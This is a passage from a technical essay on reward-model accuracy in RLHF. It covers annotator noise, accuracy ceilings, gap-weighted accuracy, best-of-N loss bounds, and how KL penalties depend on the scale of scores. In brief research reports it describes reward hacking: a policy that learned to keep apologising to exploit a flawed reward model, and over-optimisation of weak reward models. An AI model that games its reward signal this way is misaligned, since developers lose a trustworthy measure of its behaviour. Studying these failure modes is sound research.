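Some labelling errors are systematic, though. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on survey research showing that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In PRISM and PluriHarms, two sets of human ratings, they found that inconsistent annotators' errors skewed in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point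 scale. Errors like these change which answer counts as correct, so a reward model could score well by learning them.

When two responses are nearly equal, even a careful labeller may choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this on pairs of chatbot answers, one of which used stored information about the participant. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 73.9% of the 46 comparisons where they had first called one answer "much better" and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could be due to chance.

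Retesting compares each person only with themselves, so differences in taste between people cannot explain the changes. By the formula above, a retest rate of 68% implies a ceiling between 68% and 80% even for a reward model tailored to each participant. The true range may be a little higher, because switching from a preference to "about the same" also counted as a change.

Many apparent disagreements between annotators involve near-equal responses. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human annotators comparing research ideas gave the same verdict on 44.0% of pairs and chose opposite winners on 10%. On the remaining 46%, one declared a tie and the other chose a winner. Without a tie option, many of those ties would have become arbitrary choices.

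The clearest picture of how accuracy falls as responses become more similar comes from 2023. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked annotators how strongly they preferred the response they chose. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and tested each on held-out pairs of its own kind:

| Strength of preference | Helpfulness accuracy | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
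| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

If the helpfulness model were perfect and its labellers followed the Bradley-Terry model, these accuracies would correspond to gaps of about 1.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The helpfulness model was surely imperfect, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from its errors on subtle differences. But Meta's annotators also agreed less on similar responses, so the ceiling on measured accuracy fell too.

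The share of near-equal pairs grew during the project because Meta kept drawing responses from newer and better versions of Llama 2-Chat. A reward model's measured accuracy can therefore drop from one batch of labels to the next simply because the policy has improved.

Stable differences in people's preferences lower the ceiling on measured accuracy even when everyone labels carefully and consistently. Suppose 70% of users always prefer the shorter of two answers and 30% always prefer the longer. A reward model can match all of their choices if its input identifies the user, but at most 70% if it doesn't.

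Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined disagreement between annotators in two datasets with several annotators per pair. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, and left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Diverging pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read a sample of 50 diverging pairs from each dataset and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. They cited length in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%.

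These figures suggest that taste explains more disagreement than carelessness does. But they rest on the researchers' reading of each pair, and only a retest could show whether the same annotator would make the same choice again. Zhang and colleagues also note that the original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so accuracy is likely higher on the released pairs than it would be on the full set.

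Reward-model scores are a weak signal of whether two responses are close in quality. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gave the response it scored higher an average win probability of 84% on MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie.

### When majorities form a cycle

Differences in taste can also produce sets of pairs that no reward model can rank correctly all at once. Suppose a third of labellers rank three responses in the order A, B, C, a third in the order B, C, A, and a third in the order C, A, B. Each labeller is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

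A reward model can match at most two of these three majorities, because scoring A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The same limit applies to the coin-flip cycles among tied responses. Against single labels, the model's best expected agreement is 56%, the average of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. The average of $p$ is 67%, so the ceiling computed pair by pair is too high here. Majorities cannot form a cycle if all labellers follow one Bradley-Terry model, because the majority then always favours the response with the higher true reward.

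Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, express the same obstacle in terms of scores. To predict a two-thirds preference, a reward model needs a score difference of $\log 2$, or 0.69. The cycle requires this difference from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A, for a total of 2.08, but the three differences always add up to zero, whatever the scores are. A larger model or more data cannot change this. A model too coarse to tell the three responses apart gives them equal scores, which avoids the conflict but predicts 50% for every pair.

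Cycles seem to have little effect in practice, at least where someone has counted them. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers compare images from four image generators on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. The majority preferences contained a cycle for 6% to 15% of prompts, depending on the criterion, compared with the 21% expected if designers chose at random. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share a weak common order, with individual noise, rather than splitting into factions with opposing tastes. The rate was significantly below chance on only four of the nine criteria, so the evidence against factions is not overwhelming.

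Four images make six pairs. When the majority's preferences among them contain cycles, reversing one pair always removes them, so the best possible reward model disagrees with the majority on one pair out of six. At the cycle rates in *TASTE*, this lowers the highest possible agreement with the majority by 1.0 to 2.5 points, far less than a typical share of near-ties would.

### Telling noisy labels from a weak reward model

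A low score clearly reflects the model's errors when the labels are verifiable, as in the instruction-following domain of RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues also checked by hand that following the instruction had not otherwise made the response worse. The accuracy ceiling in this domain should be close to 100%, so the best model's score of 66.3% means it was wrong on about a third of the prompts.

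Comparing several reward models on the same pairs, labelled with human preferences, can show room for improvement. *DualEval* (2026) scored two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. One reached 73.9% on coding and 87.5% on mathematics, and the other 57.3% and 70.8%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports agreement with human judgement of 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% for three of its models on one held-out set. Within each comparison, the labels were the same for every model, so label noise cannot explain why the weaker models scored so much lower than the best one.

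Similar low scores from many models do not prove that the models have reached the ceiling. In *TASTE*, nine existing systems agreed with the majority of designers on between 49.9% and 54.3% of pairs, and larger versions of one model did no better. But a small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on the designers' own choices reached 61.1%.

Repeated labels give a more direct estimate of the ceiling, but the way it is calculated can inflate it. Zhu and colleagues compare their model's 61.1% with a ceiling of 74.1%, which they describe as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. They actually calculate the share of all five designers who voted with the majority. Each designer's own vote therefore helps to decide the majority, and five people flipping coins would score 69% on average.

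The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. A designer matches the majority of the other four on only 60% of pairs, counting an even split as half a match. The trained model is therefore about as accurate as a typical designer. By the same counts, two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, so the ceiling for predicting one designer's choice is between 58% and 69%. Estimates from a few labels per item have a similar bias in other fields, and *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) examines it for emotion recognition.

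With an agreement rate in hand, an evaluator can interpret a score on single labels as follows:

- Below $q$, the reward model is missing something that it could have learned.
- Between $q$ and the upper end of the range, the score may or may not be at the ceiling, and only more labels per pair can settle it.
- Well above the upper end, the test pairs may have leaked into the training data, or the annotators may not be exchangeable.

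In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants retested on their strong preferences made the same choice 73.9% of the time, which implies a ceiling on measured accuracy between 74% and 85%. Existing reward models averaged 58.8% on such pairs. Although the retest sample was small, that average is far enough below the range to attribute the shortfall to the models. The study's own reward model, trained on participants' choices about how their stored information should affect an answer, reached 72.8%.

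Many accuracy scores are published without repeated labels for the same pairs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), for example, reports accuracies between about 57% and 66% for reward models and language-model judges on parts of a human preference dataset. Without repeated labels, nobody can work out how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to the models.

A developer who has asked annotators how strongly they prefer a response can at least measure accuracy separately on the clear pairs. When Meta tested both of its reward models on the helpfulness pairs, the safety model was 16 points less accurate than the helpfulness model where annotators rated one response significantly better, but only 2.5 points less accurate where the difference was negligible. Over all pairs the gap was 7 points, because the near-ties lowered the average. According to *Llama 2*, accuracy on the more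 distinct pairs also matters most for improving the policy.

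## How ranking accuracy bounds the gain from choosing among samples

Accuracy is easiest to link to gain in best-of-N sampling, because the reward model only picks a response and the policy doesn't change. With two samples, an exact formula gives the gain. With more than two, accuracy only puts an upper bound on the loss from a bad choice, and the bound is often loose.

### Choosing between two responses

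Suppose two responses to a prompt have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. Picking one at random gives 0.7 on average. Picking the one a reward model scores higher gives 0.2 more than that if the model ranks the pair correctly and 0.2 less if it doesn't, a difference of half the reward gap either way.

The same is true of any pair. Let $\Delta$ be the reward gap, and let $c$ be 1 if the reward model picks the better response, 0 if it picks the worse one, and 1/2 if it gives equal scores and a coin flip decides. The expected gain over a random pick is $(2c-1)\Delta/2$. A perfect selector has $c=1$ on every pair and gains $\Delta/2$. Averaging both over all prompts and pairs, then dividing, gives

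$$\frac{G}{G_{\text{perfect}}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(2c-1)\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]} = 2A - 1, \qquad A = \frac{\mathbb{E}[c\,\Delta]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta]}$$

$A$ is the gap-weighted accuracy, in which each pair counts in proportion to its reward gap. The result follows from the definitions, without assumptions about how the reward model makes its mistakes. When $A$ is 50%, choosing with the reward model is no better than choosing at random, and below 50% it is worse.

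The formula explains how two reward models, each with 90% accuracy, could gain 0.50 and 0.30 on the same 100 prompts. The model that misordered only the pairs with the smallest gaps has a gap-weighted accuracy of 99.9%, so it gets 99.8% of the possible gain of 0.5005. The model that misordered only the pairs with the largest gaps has a gap-weighted accuracy of 80.0%, so it gets 60%.

The gain is at most half the average reward gap, so even a perfect selector improves results very little when a policy's responses to each prompt are all about equally good.

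When every response is either right or wrong, all gaps are 0 or 1, and $A$ is the chance that a right response outscores a wrong one to the same prompt, counting ties as half. Statisticians call this AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, and *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) uses it to evaluate models that check answers. If a policy gets a question right half the time and $A$ is 80%, best-of-two raises the success rate from 50% to 65%, compared with 75% for a perfect selector. An AUROC computed over many questions at once also compares answers to different questions, so it cannot replace $A$ in the formula.

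### Equal accuracy, unequal gains

Suppose half the pairs in a test set have a gap of 0.1 and the other half a gap of 1. One reward model guesses on the small gaps and is always right on the large ones. Another is always right on the small gaps and guesses on the large ones. Both have a ranking accuracy of 75%, but their gap-weighted accuracies are

$$A_1 = \frac{0.5\cdot 0.05 + 0.5}{0.05 + 0.5} = 95.5\%, \qquad A_2 = \frac{0.05 + 0.5\cdot 0.5}{0.05 + 0.5} = 54.5\%$$

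The first model gets 91% of the possible gain and the second gets 9%.

No reward model with 75% accuracy can fall outside this range on these pairs. An accuracy of 75% means mistakes on a quarter of the pairs, and each mistake costs the gap of its pair. The total cost is lowest when every mistake falls on a gap of 0.1 and highest when every mistake falls on a gap of 1. There are enough pairs of each kind to hold all the mistakes, so both extremes are possible. The same reasoning gives the range for other accuracies:

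| Ranking accuracy | Lowest share of possible gain | Highest share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −82% | 82% |
| 75% | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 64% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A positive gain is certain only if the reward model's accuracy on these pairs exceeds 72.5%. The range of gains is wide because the gaps differ by a factor of ten. If all gaps were equal, 75% accuracy would always give half the possible gain.

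Reward models tend to be more accurate on larger gaps, as Meta found with Llama 2, so most should be in the upper part of the range. A reward model with a systematic bias may be lower. For example, if it favours long, confident answers, its mistakes could include the prompts where a confident answer is badly wrong.

Agreement with noisy human labels distinguishes the two models better than ranking accuracy against the true reward, which is 75% for both. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers choose the better response 52.5% of the time when the reward gap is 0.1 and 73.1% of the time when it is 1. The model that ranks the large gaps correctly should therefore agree with 61.6% of single labels, compared with 51.2% for the other model and 62.8% for a perfect one. The two models achieve 90% and 10% of the perfect model's improvement over 50% agreement, almost the same as their shares of the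 gain.

This happens because a mistake on a near-tie hardly changes the expected agreement. A mistake lowers it by $2\sigma(\Delta)-1$, which is roughly proportional to the gap $\Delta$ when the gap is small. The reduction levels off at 1 for large gaps, so a disastrous choice counts about the same as a clearly bad one. Majority votes weaken the effect because, with enough votes per pair, near-ties get reliable labels and count as much as any other pair.

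Training can also ignore the size of reward gaps. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives an example in which a model assigns the better solution a probability of 50% in a pair with a large reward gap and 8% in a pair with a negligible one. The usual pairwise loss corrects the model more strongly on the second pair, because the size of the correction depends only on the error in the probability. The paper instead weights each pair by a function of its gap.

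### What ties cost

A pair can be tied in true reward, in proxy reward, in both or in neither. The table shows how much true reward best-of-two loses in each case if a coin flip decides proxy ties.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Gain over a random pick | Loss against a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Unequal, right order | $\Delta/2$ | 0 |
| Unequal | Unequal, wrong order | $-\Delta/2$ | $\Delta$ |
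| Unequal | Tied | 0 | $\Delta/2$ |
| Tied | Unequal | 0 | 0 |
| Tied | Tied | 0 | 0 |

If two responses are truly tied, the proxy does no harm by scoring them differently, since they are equally good. A proxy tie, where the proxy gives unequal responses the same score, loses the gain from choosing correctly. That loss is half as large as the loss from choosing the worse response.

The sign rule therefore penalises a reward model for breaking true ties, even though this doesn't reduce the gain from best-of-two. In the earlier test set with 20 ties among 100 pairs, the reward model that never tied scored 80% under that rule but would achieve the full possible gain. Dropping true ties and giving proxy ties half credit matches best-of-two more closely, and gap-weighted accuracy does both automatically.

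Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much proxy ties can cost. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses in two ways, and reference scores supplied with the dataset stood in for the true reward:

| Method | Proxy ties | Agreement, with half credit for ties | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each response from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
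| Comparing the two directly | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

Separate scores tied so often because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values. In many of these ties, the judge could detect a difference when it compared the two responses directly. The separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs where the reference scores favoured one response. Direct comparison produced a winner in 97.9% of these cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%.

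The shares of possible gain almost exactly equal twice the agreement minus one, which is what the formula gives if all gaps are the same size. This is a little surprising because GPT-5's accuracy in direct comparisons rose from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones, so weighting by gap should have produced a share above 61.2%. Perhaps the calculation of the gain counted every pair equally.

Gap-weighted accuracy also depends on the choice of test pairs. In a related test with four candidates per prompt, Landesberg found that scoring captured 21.0% of the possible gain when all the candidates came from similar models. Adding deliberately unhelpful responses raised this to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling good responses apart. A developer should therefore measure $A$ on the kind of candidates the reward model will choose between.

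### When perfect accuracy is optimal

Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model guarantees the best possible choice in best-of-$N$ sampling, for any policy and any $N$.

The proof considers one batch of responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ at a time. A perfectly accurate reward model puts them in the same order as the true reward, so its highest-scoring response is also a truly best one:

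$$r^*(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) = \max_{i} r^*(x, y_i)$$

Any other reward model selects from the same batch, so its selection cannot exceed this maximum. Because this holds for every batch, it also holds on average.

The proof requires only that the reward model rank a best response first. The selection is still optimal if the model misorders the other responses or gives different scores to equally good ones. Optimal here means the best choice from the samples available. If the policy gives a correct answer 1% of the time, even a perfect selector finds one in only 3.9% of batches of four. Policy-gradient training has no such guarantee, because a policy can improve very slowly even with a perfectly accurate reward model.

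### A worst-case bound for N samples

We can also derive a bound for imperfect reward models. Take two independent responses from the policy to the same prompt. Let $e$ be the probability that their reward gap exceeds $d$ and the reward model fails to score the better one higher. Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible true rewards. Then the expected loss against the best of the $N$ samples satisfies

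$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i r^*(x,y_i) - r^*(x,y_{\text{chosen}})\Big] \;\le\; d + R\cdot\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\cdot e$$

To prove it, suppose the chosen response is worse than the best one by more than $d$. The reward model must have scored it at least as high as the best one, so the two form a misranked pair with a gap above $d$. The loss is therefore at most $d$ if the batch contains no such pair, and at most $R$ otherwise. A batch has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, each with probability $e$ of being misranked in this way, so the probability of at least one such pair is at most $eN(N-1)/2$. Multiplying this probability by $R$ and adding $d$ gives the bound.

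With $N=4$, $d=0.1$, $e=0.02$ and $R=1$, the loss is at most $0.1 + 6 \times 0.02 = 0.22$. The threshold $d$ keeps near-ties from dominating the bound. If the same reward model misranks 20% of all pairs, mostly near-ties, setting $d=0$ gives a bound of $6 \times 0.2 = 1.2$, which is uninformative because the loss can never exceed 1.

At the error rates typical of reward models, the bound with $d=0$ is uninformative for more than a few samples. An error rate of 25% limits the loss to 0.25 for two samples, but for four samples the bound is 1.5, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 1. The bound is informative only if the error rate is below 16.7% at $N=4$, 0.83% at $N=16$ and 0.05% at $N=64$.

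The proof compares only the chosen response with the best one. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) uses the same idea to choose between policies using values estimated by a learned simulator. Its loss bound depends only on the error in the estimated difference in value between the chosen policy and the best one, so an error that shifts both estimates equally cancels out.

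A more careful argument could not improve the bound much without further assumptions. For example, suppose a policy produces an excellent response with true reward 1 in 1% of cases, a flawed response with true reward 0 in another 1%, and an ordinary response, also with true reward 0, in the rest. The reward model scores the flawed response highest and the excellent one next. The only misranked pairs whose true rewards differ are those with one excellent and one flawed response, which make up 0.02% of all pairs. With four samples, the bound on the loss is 0.00120 and the actual loss is 0.00118.

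### A typical case

Most reward models should do far better than the worst case. Suppose, for example, that the true and proxy rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Ranking accuracy is then $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so an accuracy of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the gain of a perfect selector under normally distributed rewards. It is the standard deviation of the true reward times the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal variables, which never exceeds $\sqrt{2\log N}$. In this model, an imperfect selector gets a share $\rho$ of that gain for every $N$, because a response whose score is $z$ standard deviations above average has an expected true reward $\rho z$ standard deviations above average. The table gives gains in standard deviations of the true reward:

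| Samples | Perfect selector | Selector with 75% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 |

At 75% accuracy, the worst-case bound guarantees no gain from four samples, while this selector gets 71% of the possible gain. Landesberg likewise estimates that 60% agreement on the chatbot data would be enough to get half the possible gain from four candidates, and 69% would be enough to get three-quarters.

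The share stays constant only if the correlation holds among the very highest scores. When $N$ is large, the selected sample almost always has one of these scores, but they are rare, so a benchmark of ordinary pairs contains little evidence about them.

### How the loss grows with N

Several papers derive bounds for best-of-N from other measures of a reward model's error. When answers are either right or wrong and a verifier accepts or rejects each one, the possible loss grows with $N$ rather than with the number of pairs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) considers a system that submits a random accepted answer. Accepting wrong answers lowers its success rate by at most $N$ times the false-positive rate, which is the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer. Suppose a policy is right 30% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. With four samples,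 the bound is 8 percentage points and the actual loss is 1.6.

For rewards on a continuous scale, *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far best-of-N can fall short of any other policy, such as an ideal one. The bound depends on $\varepsilon$, the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference model's responses. Part of the bound shrinks as $N$ grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The other part grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

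The growing part arises because a response can be chosen in best-of-N only if it is in the batch, so its probability of being chosen is at most $N$ times its probability under the reference model. The average error on chosen responses is therefore at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound is 0.1 for four samples and 0.5 for a hundred.

Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows at about this rate. In some cases, even the best choice of $N$ leaves a loss of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible method would reach order $\varepsilon$. They propose InferenceTimePessimism, which reaches order $\varepsilon$ and chooses responses with a probability that rises with their score instead of always taking the top one. Best-of-N can match it if the comparison policy never produces a response that is extremely rare under the reference model.

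*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a similar modification, soft best-of-N. In its experiments, best-of-N could over-optimise a weak reward model, and the soft version reduced the problem.

Squared error is an awkward measure for best-of-N, because doubling every score changes the error but not which response is chosen. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead use the share of response pairs that the reward model ranks differently from the true reward. A pair tied under only one of the two rewards counts as half an error. They also replace average true reward with the win rate, the chance that the chosen response is better than a fresh response from the reference model, with ties counting half.

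They prove that the win rate according to the true reward differs from the win rate according to the proxy reward by at most $N$ times this pairwise error. If the reward model never ties, the best of $N$ samples has a proxy win rate of $N/(N+1)$. The true win rate is therefore at least

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - N\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the pairwise error. With an error of 2%, the guaranteed win rate is 72% for four samples, peaks at 74% for six and drops to 55% for twenty. With an error of 25%, the guarantee is below 50% for every $N$, so it doesn't rule out a policy that is worse than the reference model.

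The bound grows with $N$ instead of $N^2$ partly because this measure counts it as an error when a reward model gives different scores to two equally good responses. In the example with excellent, flawed and ordinary responses, only 0.02% of all pairs were misranked and differed in true quality. The pairwise error was 1% because the reward model also scored flawed responses above ordinary ones that were equally bad.

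Sriraman and Block prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ has the best worst-case guarantee on win rate of any method of choosing among samples. They argue that win rate is often the more natural goal, since human labels indicate which response is better but not by how much. However, win rate, like ranking accuracy, ignores the size of the differences. A policy that is slightly better than the reference model on 99% of prompts and disastrous on the rest has an excellent win rate but may have a lower average reward.

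A small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average reward. If rewards have no upper limit, the loss can be arbitrarily large even as the pairwise error approaches zero, because the few misranked pairs can differ enormously in reward. The bound for $N$ samples avoids this only by assuming that rewards have a finite range $R$.

Sriraman and Block suggest picking at random from the top-scoring fraction of the samples, so that the guarantee does not fall as $N$ grows. For example, a developer might draw 100 responses and pick one of the top 20 at random. No response is then more than five times as likely as under the reference model, so with a pairwise error of 2% the win rate is at least 79%. Drawing more samples does not lower this guaranteed minimum if the developer still picks from the top fifth.

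Another option is to estimate how well different values of $N$ would work before choosing one. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) tested this in simulations with up to 256 samples. Ordinary best-of-N did best while the scores matched the true reward, but its performance collapsed once the scores became exploitable. At every level of score error tested, the rules that estimated the gain first did no worse on average than taking a single sample.

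## Why the bound weakens under stronger optimisation

The guarantees for best-of-N weaken as N grows, and training can push a policy much further towards high scores than picking from a few samples does. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all of different quality, and a reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Only the 999 pairs that include that response are in the wrong order, out of 499,500 pairs in total, so the ranking accuracy is 99.8%. Yet a policy that always gives the response with the highest proxy reward gives the worst response every time.

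The same construction works at any accuracy below 100%. With $n$ responses the error rate is $2/n$, so a million responses give an accuracy of 99.9998%. Ranking accuracy alone therefore guarantees nothing about a policy that optimises the proxy reward without limit.

With limited optimisation, the same reward model is very useful. Let the true rewards be evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and let the reference model give every response equally often. Best-of-N then has these results:

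| Samples | Chance that the batch contains the worst response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| 31 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 |

The average peaks at about 31 samples. Beyond about 700, choosing with the reward model is worse than choosing at random.

Real reward models make similar mistakes. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, a reward model gave a wrong answer to a mathematics problem a score in the 99.8th percentile of all scored responses. The answer was long and laid out its reasoning in steps, like a good answer, but it ignored the required format. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to exploit this and kept apologising until the training run collapsed.

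### The sizes of the scores

RLHF normally limits optimisation with the KL penalty. The optimal policy weights each response's reference probability by $\exp(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta)$, so the result depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose the proxy rewards of the 1,000 responses are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with the worst response at 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy gives that response only 2% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.93. Raising the response's score to 2 doesn't change the order or the accuracy, but the policy then gives it almost every time.

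The gaps between scores matter even when the order is perfect. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference model and have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with $\beta = 1$. A reward model that scores them 0, 1 and 2 has an accuracy of 100%, and so does one that scores them 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The optimal policy has a mean true reward of 1.58 with the first reward model but only 1.07 with the second, barely above the reference model's 1.00.

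The developer could have solved the problem here by using a smaller $\beta$, because scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 with $\beta = 0.1$ give exactly the same policy as scores of 0, 1 and 2 with $\beta = 1$. Without a KL penalty, uniform rescaling may not matter at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, expected it to have little effect on their reinforcement learning runs because their optimiser, Adam, adjusts for the size of the loss.

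No choice of $\beta$ can undo uneven compression, though. Suppose the three scores are 0, 1.99 and 2, so that the reward model barely separates the best response from the middling one. With $\beta = 0.8$, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.27, the same as with accurate scores and $\beta = 1$, but its mean true reward is 1.44 instead of 1.58. A much smaller $\beta$ would separate the top two responses, but it would also move the policy much further from the reference model.

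Compression can also vary between prompts, but a training run usually uses one $\beta$ for all of them. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1 corrects the compression on prompts with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2. But on another prompt, the reward model may score responses with the same true rewards at 0, 2 and 1.5, wrongly ranking the second-best response first. Lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 on that prompt reduces the mean true reward from 1.27 to 1.01.

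Uneven compression is sometimes an improvement. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare two responses that people would prefer to a fixed reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. Few people would notice much difference between them. Yet with Bradley-Terry scores and a KL coefficient of 1, training makes the slightly better response about 10 times likelier relative to the other than it was before. Wang and colleagues replace the score with

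$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. This keeps the order of the responses but flattens the scores above the reference answer, and the factor drops from 10 to 1.01. In their experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed scores produced higher win rates for the same KL divergence. Training on the original scores gave worse results once the policy had moved far from its starting point. Since the transformation leaves every pair in the same order, ranking accuracy cannot detect the improvement.

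### When preserving the order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the order of the true reward. Their argument has three premises:

- A good reward model puts any two responses in the same order as the true reward does.
- All reward models that meet this condition lead to the same result when a developer optimises against them.
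- A model that predicts the order with high accuracy is close enough to meeting it.

The first premise's condition is stricter than necessary. It covers responses to different prompts, even though adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither best-of-N nor the optimal policy. It also requires a strict order, which is impossible if two responses have the same true reward.

Whether the second premise holds depends on how the developer uses the score:

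| Use of the score | Does the order alone determine the result? |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Yes |
| Always giving the top-scoring response | Yes |
| Optimal policy with a KL penalty | No |
| PPO and RLOO | No, because advantages depend on distances between scores |
| GRPO | No, although rescaling all the scores for one prompt equally has no effect |
| Training on ranks or percentiles | Yes |

Sun and colleagues say that the order of the scores is sufficient for sampling-based optimisation and for contextual bandits, in which a system chooses one action for each situation. They are right about those settings, but the claim doesn't extend to the usual form of RLHF, as the example with scores of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 shows.

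A developer can make the second premise true by discarding the distances between scores. *InfAlign* (2024) converts each score into its percentile among the reference model's responses, which stays the same under any order-preserving change to the scores. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how GRPO calculates advantages. The highest-scoring response to a prompt gets an advantage of 2, the lowest gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them. Scores of 0, 1.99 and 2 then have the same effect as 0, 1 and 2.

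Choi and colleagues tested this on summarisation and chat with Qwen3 models of three sizes. On summarisation with the largest model, GOPO reached GRPO's final validation score in only 100 steps. A language-model judge also preferred GOPO's responses through most of training. But with eight responses per prompt, GOPO's average squared advantage is 1.7 times that of GRPO, so some of the speed may come from larger updates rather than from the use of ranks. Ranks also discard how large the differences in reward are, so a near-tie can get the same push as a choice between a good answer and a terrible one.

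The third premise is the weakest. Sun and colleagues support it with a proposition that uses a reward model's agreement with human labels to guarantee a minimum accuracy against the true reward. If the model agrees with 99.75% of labels, the best guarantee is that it orders at least 80% of pairs correctly, minus the percentage of pairs on which annotators are right less than 98.7% of the time. Real preference data is far from meeting these conditions, since the InstructGPT labellers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. Even a guaranteed accuracy of 99.8% would not rule out a reward model that ranks the worst of 1,000 responses first.

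### How far the error rate can grow

A benchmark or validation set measures accuracy on one distribution of responses, and training then moves the policy to another. Coverage describes how far apart the two are. Suppose that no response is more than $C$ times as likely under the new policy as under the reference model. For two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt,

$$\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi(y'\mid x) \;\le\; C^2\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)$$

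Summing over all misranked pairs shows that the error rate on pairs from the new policy is at most $C^2$ times the rate on pairs from the reference model.

Best-of-four makes no response more than four times as likely, so an error rate of 2% could rise to at most 32%. For the optimal policy with a KL penalty, $C$ is at most $e^{R_\phi/\beta}$, where $R_\phi$ is the difference between the highest and lowest proxy rewards. If the scores range from 0 to 1, this limit is 2.7 with $\beta = 1$ and about 485 million with $\beta = 0.05$, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

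The error rate can grow by the full factor of $C^2$. Suppose a reward model identifies the best 1% of the reference model's responses but ranks them in reverse order, and gets every other pair right. It misranks only 0.01% of the reference model's pairs. A policy that produces only those top responses has $C = 100$, and the reward model misranks all of its pairs.

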